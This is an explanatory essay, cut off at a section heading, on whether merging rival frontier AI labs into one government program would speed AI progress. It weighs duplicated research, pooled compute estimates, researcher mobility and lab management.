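# Rival AI Labs or One Consolidated Program: Duplicated Work and Diverse Research Bets

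## What the labs do in parallel and what one program could mean

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. There are only a handful, nearly all in the United States and China, and they are building broadly similar large, general-purpose models at the same time. These models write, program, work through scientific problems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Each lab pays for its own chips, hires its own researchers and keeps most of its methods secret. In recent years, some politicians, officials and writers have proposed that a government combine some or all of this work in one program. Whether that would produce more capable AI sooner depends a good deal on how much of the labs' work is duplicated and how much consists of different attempts at unsolved problems.

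Three American labs lead in December 2026: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) also train very large models. The main Chinese labs include Alibaba, which makes Qwen, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The strongest Chinese models are some months behind the American ones.

Some labs already save work by using what their rivals did first, with or without permission. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Anyone can build on a published model without repeating the expensive training, and by March 2026 other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. Labs can also copy capabilities from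 unpublished models, usually by putting many questions to a rival's model and training their own on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

### How a lab makes a model

A lab starts by collecting trillions of words from web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives, and adds text that earlier models generated. Its staff write software to remove spam and duplicates, then decide how much code and mathematics to include and how many languages to cover.

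In pretraining, the model reads this material one fragment at a time and predicts the next. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. A large run uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months, and researchers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations and Grok 3, an xAI model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^26, nearly twenty times as many.

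A pretrained model is good at continuing text but rather bad at finishing a job, and reinforcement learning corrects much of that weakness. The lab gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program or solving an equation, and lets it try each one many times. Software scores every attempt by running the code, checking the answer or having another model grade it, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The lab needs a huge stock of tasks with scoring that the model cannot easily exploit, and building that stock is slow and fiddly.

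Much of the research happens before any of this, in smaller experiments. Suppose a researcher thinks of a better way to arrange the network. A full-size test would cost as much as the real thing, so the researcher trains a series of small models of increasing size, with and without the change, and plots how the prediction error falls as the compute grows. The points usually lie close to a curve of the form

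error ≈ E + a × C^(−b)

where C is the compute, E is a floor below which the error will not go, and a and b are constants that the researcher fits to the small runs. Extending the curve gives a forecast for the full-size model. The forecast can fail, because some changes that help a small model stop helping a large one, so labs climb through several sizes before they commit.

Scaling experiments and the trial runs that labs call "derisking runs" take time, and Berg and Ho treat this as a bottleneck even for a program with far more chips. They think it may partly explain why GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, needed more time and much more human effort than expected. A merger could give researchers more chips for each experiment, but they would still have to wait for the results of one experiment before starting another that depends on them.

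Each lab carries out nearly every step in this sequence separately. It gathers and cleans its own data, fits its own curves, pays for its own pretraining run, writes its own reinforcement learning tasks and tests the finished model for dangerous behaviour. The labs do share published research and open-source software, and they buy from a small set of chip suppliers. But they rarely share failed results, because a lab has little reason to tell its rivals that an idea did not work. Several labs may therefore spend months on the same dead end without outsiders knowing.

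### Duplication and parallel approaches

Duplication means that two or more teams do the same work in the same way, so the others add little to what the first finds. In data cleaning, for example, two labs download the same public web pages, strip out the same junk and end up with nearly the same text. If they had done it once and shared the result, each would have lost almost nothing.

Parallel approaches are different methods pursued at the same time toward one goal, where success with any one of them would be enough. Suppose two labs want a model that can prove hard theorems. One trains its model to reason at length in ordinary English and scores the final answer. The other trains its model to write proofs in a formal language that a program can check line by line. Nobody knows beforehand which method will work better. If the formal-language method stalls, the English one is already under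 way, which saves the months it would take to start it from scratch.

When two labs pretrain similar networks on similar data, the second run is mostly duplication, but each run is also a backup in case the other goes wrong through a software fault or a bad early decision. Conversely, two methods that look different may rest on the same assumption, for instance that larger pretraining runs will keep producing better models. If the assumption is false, both fail. Research bets linked in this way are correlated bets, and they make the number of labs a poor guide to the number of independent approaches.

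### Three ways to organise the work

Each rival lab currently controls its own compute, staff and research plan. The number of approaches the field tries depends on what a few research chiefs believe and what their investors will pay for, and nobody sets it for the field as a whole. A good idea spreads when its inventors publish it, when staff change employers, or when rivals see a new product and work out how to match it. The adoption lag is the time between one lab's first use of a method and its use by rivals. During that time, most of the field works with the older method.

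The alternative is a consolidated program, in which one organisation takes over the compute, staff and research plan of several rival labs. It could take two quite different forms, which people arguing for or against "a Manhattan Project for AI" often treat as one.

A program with one research plan would commit all its resources to whatever method its leaders judged best. Pooling alone would give the largest American project four to five times the compute it has now, Berg and Ho estimate, and the program would have one data pipeline and one main training run instead of several. Its leaders could still try other methods later, but this series strategy, in which they turn to the next approach only if the first fails, would lose time whenever the first choice was wrong.

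In a program with several teams, one group would handle shared work such as cleaning data, while separate teams worked on different methods and the director moved chips and people between them as results came in. The usual model is the wartime Manhattan Project, which pursued more than one route to a bomb at the same time. The teams might well still compete. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) allows for racing between teams inside a single project, and lists reduced innovation and more bureaucracy among the things that could slow such a project down.

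Rival labs and a program with several teams differ mainly in who can close a team. A lab that believes in an unpopular method can pursue it for as long as somebody funds it, while the same team inside one program needs the director's consent every year. But the director sees all the results, including the failures, and can stop several teams from repeating the same failed approach. Forethought describes a mixed form, a single project whose models many companies could adapt and sell. This would bring back rivalry in products but not in basic research.

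This comparison is about how soon each arrangement is likely to produce more capable AI. For a given level of ability, let P(t) be the probability that somebody working under an arrangement has reached it by date t. The arrangement with the higher P(t) is better for that date, but a different one may be better for a later date. A concentrated push on one method might have the best chance of success within two years and then stall, while a scattered set of slower teams overtakes it by year five. A claim that one arrangement is faster therefore needs to specify a date and a level of ability. Safety rules, secrecy and the concentration of power matter to this comparison only so far as they change P(t).

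### Where the idea of a state program stands

The best-known official proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. It recommended that Congress authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top grade in a federal system under which suppliers must fill government orders before others.

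Neither measure would merge one lab with another. The contracts would go to more than one company, and the commissioners don't specify how many research plans the program should have. A government could carry out this recommendation and keep every rival lab in business. Berg and Ho define an "AI Manhattan Project" more strictly, as a project started by the US government in which private AI resources such as compute are pooled and spending reaches a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program at its peak (about 0.4 and 0.8 percent, respectively). This definition describes a consolidated program, but it also doesn't specify whether the pooled compute would serve one approach or several.

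The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime bomb effort, also repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in the first half of 2025. In November of that year President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, and American officials again drew the comparison, this time to describe the mission's urgency and ambition. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The money supports 278 projects that use AI to speed up research in other fields, including nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. The department chose them from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the Chinese article *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (Huxiu, 2026). The Genesis Mission has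 little in common with a frontier lab beyond the computers, and its organisation, with hundreds of teams and a competition for funds, is very far from a single research plan.

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take direct equity stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that the leading companies give US sovereign funds five percent of their shares (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A five percent stake would entitle the government to dividends but would not let it choose the companies' research plans.

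On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The White House presented an accord with the industry at the same time, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force's task is to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate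 US AI Policy*, though its name could suggest a program to build a superintelligent system.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes three proposals in Congress for a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which the article says would in effect formalise what the administration already does. So "rival labs as now" includes a government with some say over releases. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve, or what goes into developing them. Such limits would lower P(t) whether the labs merged or not. A separate bill would ban artificial superintelligence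 outright, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The administration says it is worried about speed. Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Yet the stakes, the accord, the Force and the audits would all leave the labs as separate companies with separate research plans. The Manhattan Project comparison also has critics, including Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Some people openly advocate outright public ownership. One is the journalist Ackerman (2026), whose *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* cites the danger of the technology and the power of the people who own it. Other writers claim that a merged program would also be faster, and that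 claim rests largely on compute.

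## The case for one program

People who think a merged program would be faster usually start by arguing that the labs are alike. They believe that every frontier lab already knows the recipe (train a large neural network on most of the public internet, then use reinforcement learning), and that progress depends mainly on how many chips a single lab can use. In their view, rival labs waste chips, and the time of the few people who know how to use them, by repeating each other's work.

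Robin Li, who runs the Chinese search company Baidu, was an early critic of duplicated work. He told an industry event that "constantly redeveloping foundational large models represents an enormous waste of social resources" (Fortune, 2023). The following year he said that competition among more than 100 Chinese models was wasting computing power in particular (Tom's Hardware, *China's AI model glut is a 'significant waste of resources'*). But Li wanted most developers to write applications for a few large models, so his complaint has little bearing on whether the best two or three labs should merge.

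The Liberty Pear's blog series *Nationalize AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the market leaders and concludes that "much of their effort is duplicated". The blogger does not measure the duplication and admits that the technical details are "hand-wavy". A post on the LessWrong forum, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, makes the scale argument most bluntly, claiming that "Scale is all-dominant" and that OpenAI has no algorithm its competitors could not copy within 6 to 12 months. Its author expected the labs to merge for commercial reasons, without government involvement, until two or three remained.

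Economists make a related argument that a model is expensive to develop but cheap to run, so its average cost falls as more people use it, and that one company can make several models for less than several companies can. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says both effects push the industry towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. The savings could pay for more chips, though a monopolist might just keep the money.

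### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known case for a state program after leaving his job as a researcher at OpenAI. He now runs an AI hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts AI progress by "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. He adds up the growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, and expects the two together to multiply "effective compute" about 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027. He expects this to bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He writes of the models that "you scale them up, and they learn more". If he is right, whoever gathers the most chips should make that jump first.

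The chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the US government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The government might work with the labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies. He doesn't expect literal nationalisation. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The program would "bring together our best scientists, use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train most models) and include allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea.

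Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive rather than normative. When he does argue that the project is necessary, his reasons are mostly security and control. He thinks that private labs cannot keep Chinese spies out, that no chief executive should command a weapon of this kind, and that competing labs would struggle to slow down together when safety required it. None of this would make the American effort faster, and slowing down for safety would make it slower. He also expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. Officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his early uranium research, and Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the bomb by at least a year. As of December 2026, the period Aschenbrenner named for the start of the project has just begun, and the labs are still separate companies.

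Other advocates also rely on arguments that have little to do with speed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) treats Chinese espionage as the reason for closer government involvement. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a public-interest argument that the two companies' founders promised to put humanity first, but market incentives turned the companies into ordinary corporations guarding investor value. The numbers on speed come from researchers who were not advocating a merger.

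### How much compute a merger would pool

In a July 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. They said the analysis was neither a policy recommendation nor a prediction.

They got there in two ways. The first starts from money. The Apollo program's peak share of national income would be about $244 billion a year today, and they suppose that the project spends this for three years, with 80 percent going on hardware. A dollar buys about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, and this improves by 30 percent a year. The chips run for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) at 40 percent of their rated speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles their output:

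0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29

The second estimate starts from the chips that American companies would probably buy anyway. If sales by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, followed their trend, the total would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Running all of them for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations and require 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have the project's orders filled first.

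On the existing trend, a run of this size would arrive around the end of the decade, so the project would gain about two years. Berg and Ho attribute roughly one of them to merging alone, which would put four to five times as much compute under the largest project. The conversion into time is simple. If merging multiplies the leader's compute by m, and that compute would have grown g-fold a year anyway, the merger saves

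T = ln(m) / ln(g) years.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a factor of four to five equals ten to twelve months of growth.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) allows a better estimate of m. It gives the compute that each of five American labs used at the end of 2025, including compute used to serve customers. The last column divides the five-lab total, about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, by each lab's figure.

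| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Gain from pooling all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 3.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.9× |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.1× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2× |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10× |

SpaceXAI's researchers would gain most, but the date when anyone first reaches a given ability depends more on the leader's gain. A 3.5-fold gain saves a little over nine months if growth is fivefold a year. If growth slowed to threefold a year, it would save about fourteen months, and at twofold nearly twenty-two.

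Such a slowdown is quite likely. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI warns in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that this could end within a few years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. Labs have also made training runs bigger by making them longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that labs will reach this limit around 2027. So the argument for pooling chips may be stronger in 2029 than it was when Berg and Ho made their estimate.

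### Repeated dead ends

A larger final run may not be the main benefit of consolidation, though. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, computer-generated training data and unreleased models. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Zhipu (now Z.ai), two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation actually performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

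OpenAI could therefore have made its final runs several times larger in 2024 without a merger, by taking chips away from experiments, but it evidently thought the experiments were worth more. A merger would mostly enlarge this search for methods that work, and that is where its advocates have their best argument. Frontier labs face many of the same open questions at the same time, and because they don't share their failures, each may spend money on the same dead end.

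Suppose that n labs have equal research budgets and that a share s of each lab's experiments is work that all the others also do. If they pooled their results and never repeated an experiment, the same budget would cover more ground by a factor of

n / (n − (n − 1)s).

For five labs, the factor is about 1.2 if a fifth of the work overlaps, 1.7 if half does, and 2.8 if four-fifths does. Nobody outside the labs knows how much overlaps. The 9.6 percent figure shows how much money goes into the search, so it gives only an upper limit on the waste.

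Companies slightly behind the frontier offer some evidence on whether labs repeat each other's work. If they could easily learn what works, they would run fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 12 percent without its video models, and Zhipu's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Another Epoch AI article concludes that copying isn't enough to spare followers the cost of experiments. This helps the case for merging, although some of those experiments may adapt a borrowed method to the company's own data and chips.

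Researchers who change labs also bring knowledge of what didn't work at the last one. Top researchers keep moving between the leading labs, which all hire from the same small pool, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Advocates of a single program can fairly reply that it would use these scarce people better than competitive bidding does. Still, the more often researchers move, the smaller s is likely to be.

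### What needs a merger and what needs only money

Merging accounts for only about half of Berg and Ho's two-year acceleration. The rest depends on Apollo-scale government spending on AI, and private companies already spend more than that without merging. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion this year, about 2 percent of national income. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, the world will have about 60 million by the end of the year. Berg and Ho had estimated that the United States would have 27 million by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity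 at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would take about thirteen months to grow 3.5 times, the increase a merger would give OpenAI.

Most of this money doesn't reach a frontier lab. The five labs in the table probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran cloud services, smaller companies' models and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Critics can reasonably object that merging the labs would leave most of the chips where they are. Aschenbrenner's "every GPU we can find" implies taking the other chips too. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and their frontier labs may use only half of that. But the other half earns money, and so does roughly half of OpenAI's compute, which serves its customers. A program that took all 6.1 million H100 equivalents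 and served no customers would have about seven times OpenAI's present research compute. It would also have no revenue, so taxpayers would need to pay for the next generation of chips.

Rivals can also rent chips from each other. Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the two or three largest labs to each hold 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, without any merger in the United States, but expected China to unify its compute in one national effort. Chinese authorities already use state-backed bodies such as the Peng Cheng Lab to pool resources for training models, partly because American export controls have made chips scarce there, according to MERICS, a German research institute.

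Labs that rent compute bid against each other for a supply that can't grow quickly, and the price of a GPU hour has risen by about 30 percent this year. Some of the extra money they spend therefore buys no extra compute. A merger would end this bidding, put most of the frontier compute behind one research plan at once, and open every lab's record of failures to the others. Money alone wouldn't do these things, although separate labs could agree to share failed results.

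### Time that more chips cannot buy

More compute doesn't shorten every step of developing a model. The run that Berg and Ho describe would be about 500 times the size of the largest known when they wrote, and the program would still have to work up to it one experiment at a time. Suppose a new model takes twelve months, six waiting for chips to finish and six for people to read the results, find the bugs and decide what to try next. With 3.5 times the chips, the first six months shrink to less than two and the whole takes just under eight, which is about 1.6 times as fast rather than 3.5.

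Merging takes time too. The labs train at many sites on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, each with its own software, and the merged staff would have to agree on one set of tools before they could use all the chips together. Nobody has tried this with several rival companies, though Google combined its own two labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. Aschenbrenner wants the government to start a couple of years before superintelligence arrives, to leave time to build "a functioning merged lab". If pooling compute saves roughly nine months, a merger that disrupted research for a year would lower the chance of success at any early date and help only later.

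Other governments could also reduce the gain. Forethought points out that a single American project might prompt China to blockade Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, leaving the project with only the chips it already had.

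## The case for keeping rival labs

People who want to keep the labs apart mostly accept that a merged program would have more chips, but they doubt that it would use them as well. In Forethought's note on a single project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the speed-up from pooled compute against possible slowdowns from bureaucracy, reduced innovation and Chinese interference. They leave the net effect on speed open, and tentatively prefer several projects because they worry about concentrated power.

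John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued that centralisation would probably slow progress in capabilities massively, and his main example was fusion research. He thought this was the most important consideration and that it had been overlooked. He granted that the Manhattan Project had sped up work on the bomb, but only because hardly anyone in the West had been working on one before. Several well-funded companies are already working on AI, so a merged program would have to make faster progress than they do now. The reasons to doubt that it would are largely independent of each other, and some are much stronger than others.

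### Nobody knows which method will work

Rival labs are worth keeping because even the people closest to the work misjudge what it will take to build a far more capable model. If they knew how, one lab could do it and the others would add little. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, used to think scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI. He now thinks models also need to learn continuously, instead of only during training, and to handle images and sound as well as text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* (2026). A director who held Tworek's earlier view could have committed a whole national program to a method Tworek now considers insufficient.

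When there are several labs, a mistake of this kind sets back only the labs that make it, provided the others are doing something different. Those other labs also need enough compute to test their methods properly, since a good idea can look bad when tried on too few chips.

The best objection comes from Tworek himself. He says the major labs are all doing the same thing, optimising the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. He adds that most users can't tell the best models apart, and that anyone who wants to work outside the mainstream will struggle to find a place. If he is right, the labs' research bets are highly correlated, and merging the labs would end a lot of duplication with little loss of variety.

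He also blames competition for the sameness. Labs must keep showing strength to hold on to users and justify their spending on chips. Researchers earn so much that they would rather chase a quick success than risk their jobs on an unusual idea. A government program would have no subscribers to please, so its director could in principle reserve a tenth of the chips for methods that most of the staff expect to fail.

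Tworek was explaining why he had left OpenAI, so he had some reason to describe the big labs as all alike. Even if they are alike, a merged program would not necessarily be more adventurous. A researcher with an unpopular idea can now take it to several research chiefs, who may share most of their assumptions but not all, whereas a merged program would have only one. Having several chiefs helps only to the extent that they decide independently, but it takes only one who disagrees with the others to get an idea tested.

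### Researchers who leave

Rival labs also give researchers somewhere else to work. Top researchers tell Axios that, besides money, they care about access to compute, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. If one lab denies them these, they can take what they know to another or raise money for a new one. This can speed up progress only if another lab or a funder agrees to back them and they get enough chips to do the work.

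Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 shows how a researcher can continue their work at a rival lab. Leike had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. After resigning, he complained that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", as Wccftech reported. OpenAI disbanded the team. Less than two weeks after leaving, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, to continue the same mission, according to Quartz. His new team's work would include automating alignment research and weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

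Two years later, Anthropic had results that combined the two. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues, describes AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and refine them on the weak-to-strong problem. Scores run from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

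This is a good example of research that survived the closure of its team, but it is weaker evidence about how rivalry affects the speed of AI progress. The experiments used small models and aimed to make AI safer, though agents that can do this kind of research might also speed up work on capabilities. OpenAI might also have returned to the problem later. Still, under a single program, Leike would have had to persuade the same managers who had kept him short of chips, or leave frontier AI research.

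Tworek's own departure bears more directly on capability. He joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, and came to run its reasoning-model team. He left in January 2026 "to try and explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He then founded Core Automation, which The Decoder says is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and network designs meant to scale better than Transformers. He helped build the big labs' current method and is now betting on a different one, though it is unknown whether it will work.

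Researchers of this standing can raise a great deal of money. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March. Jeff Dean and three other Google veterans left in August to found Discovery Loop, which builds AI agents that run experiments and learn from them, starting with the company's own machine-learning work. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has 43 staff and has just raised $1.2 billion. Dean's case fits the argument less neatly, because when an interviewer asked what he could do outside Google that he couldn't do inside, he talked about focus and did not mention any idea that Google had turned down. Google also became an investor and will supply cloud computing, according to *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026).

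One objection is that new labs are usually too small to matter. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is about a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and then lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took the earlier departures as a sign that new labs struggle to compete with established ones in general-purpose models, although DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have managed to do so in China. Departures also hurt the labs people leave by interrupting projects and unsettling colleagues. Many people move simply for better pay, which doesn't advance neglected ideas.

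A new lab can contribute without matching the leaders at everything. A small team can show that a method works at modest scale, and a large lab can then copy it or hire the team. Dean pointed out that cloud computing now lets a small, well-funded team rent computing power that only companies as large as Google used to have. Small teams could still do this after a merger of the top labs, as long as cloud companies kept renting out chips. If the program instead used "every GPU we can find", as Aschenbrenner wants, even well-funded founders would have no chips to rent.

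### Finding the best-run lab

Even if every lab had the same method and chips, some would progress faster than others. Xavier O'Rourke made this point in a comment on Forethought's note, arguing that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire and promote, how to debug a training run, what to write down and how to pass knowledge between teams. He thought the effects of these decisions might compound until a badly managed lab with ten times the money fell well behind a well-managed one. He expected a single project to be managed less well than the best of several competing companies, and his "gut feeling" was that full consolidation would slow AI down.

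A rough calculation shows how bad the management would have to be. Suppose a well-run lab needs w months of waiting for chips and h months of human work to produce a new model. A merged lab has m times the chips, but its people take k times as long over their part. The merged lab is slower if

w/m + kh > w + h, which is the same as k > 1 + (w/h)(1 − 1/m).

If waiting and human work each take six months, and the merger gives the leading lab 3.5 times its chips, the merged lab is slower if its people take more than about 1.7 times as long. With ten times the chips, the threshold is 1.9, and it can't exceed 2 because chips shorten only the waiting. O'Rourke's claim about a tenfold budget is therefore possible, but only if management is so poor that people take nearly twice as long as they would in the best lab. Ordinary bureaucracy that made everyone's work take a fifth longer would leave the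 merged lab well ahead.

Hadshar tentatively agreed with O'Rourke that consolidation was more likely to slow things down. But she said she hadn't thought deeply about how much more compute a central project would have, and could change her mind if it were a lot more. Consolidation would likely give the leading lab around three and a half times as much compute, which is large enough that she might.

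There is some evidence that well-run labs beat richer ones. Tworek thinks that focus and strong execution let Anthropic do remarkable work on coding models with less compute and a smaller team. He also thinks Google caught up with OpenAI partly because OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly. But OpenAI had only about one and a half times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's success shows that a good lab can make up a gap of that size, but it is weak evidence about a gap more than twice as large.

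OpenAI built GPT-3 and Google did not, despite Google's vast computing resources. David Luan, who worked on language models at OpenAI and then at Google, blames the internal credit market Google used to divide computing power among its researchers, according to *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Summify's summary of an interview with him. If he is right, the richer company lost because of an allocation rule, and the field found out only because another lab worked differently. Supporters of a merger could argue that a program with one plan would not spread its chips too thinly, as Google apparently did, but this helps only if the person making the plan believes in the right method. Google as a whole did not commit to scaling until a rival had shown what it could do.

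Rival labs remain useful after one has taken the lead, because the best lab in one year may not be the best in the next. Supporters of a merger usually answer that competition has already identified the best lab, so a merger in 2026 could put its leaders in charge. Hadshar and Davidson's definition of centralising even includes shutting down every project but the leading one. But a lab's management can change overnight. In August, Google named a new leader for its AI lab in place of Demis Hassabis, and both co-leads of its Gemini models left on the same day, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind shakeup*. OpenAI and Anthropic carried on regardless. A similar upheaval in a sole program would disrupt the whole American frontier at once, and the government would choose the next director, possibly for reasons that have little to do with running experiments.

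### Pressure to move fast

Rivalry also gives each lab a reason to hurry. A company that releases a better model six months late may lose customers and some of its best staff. Hadshar and Davidson accept that competing projects have incentives to build capabilities before others do, though they count this mainly as a danger, because labs in a hurry may neglect safety. On speed alone, this incentive favours rival labs. A sole program could more easily stop for several months to investigate a worrying result, because its director would not have to worry about a competitor's launch.

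This argument assumes that the pressure would largely disappear after a merger, which is doubtful. An American program would still be racing against China, and political leaders who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it would want results. Hadshar and Davidson think that centralisation might prompt China to speed up too, which would maintain the pressure. Teams inside the program could also compete with each other, although losing an internal contest is usually less frightening than having your company fail.

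Competitive pressure can also steer research in the wrong direction. Tworek complains that the contest for the best model rewards small, reliable improvements to the existing method. This pressure probably raises P(t) for abilities the current method can reach within a year or two, but it may lower P(t) for abilities that need a new kind of network, because no lab wants to fall behind for two years while it looks for one.

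Rivalry has these benefits only while several labs can afford to compete. Hadshar and Davidson argue that rising costs need not leave only one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. One project might still be cheaper, but they think competition could produce enough extra innovation to repay the cost of the second.

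## Two views that reject the choice

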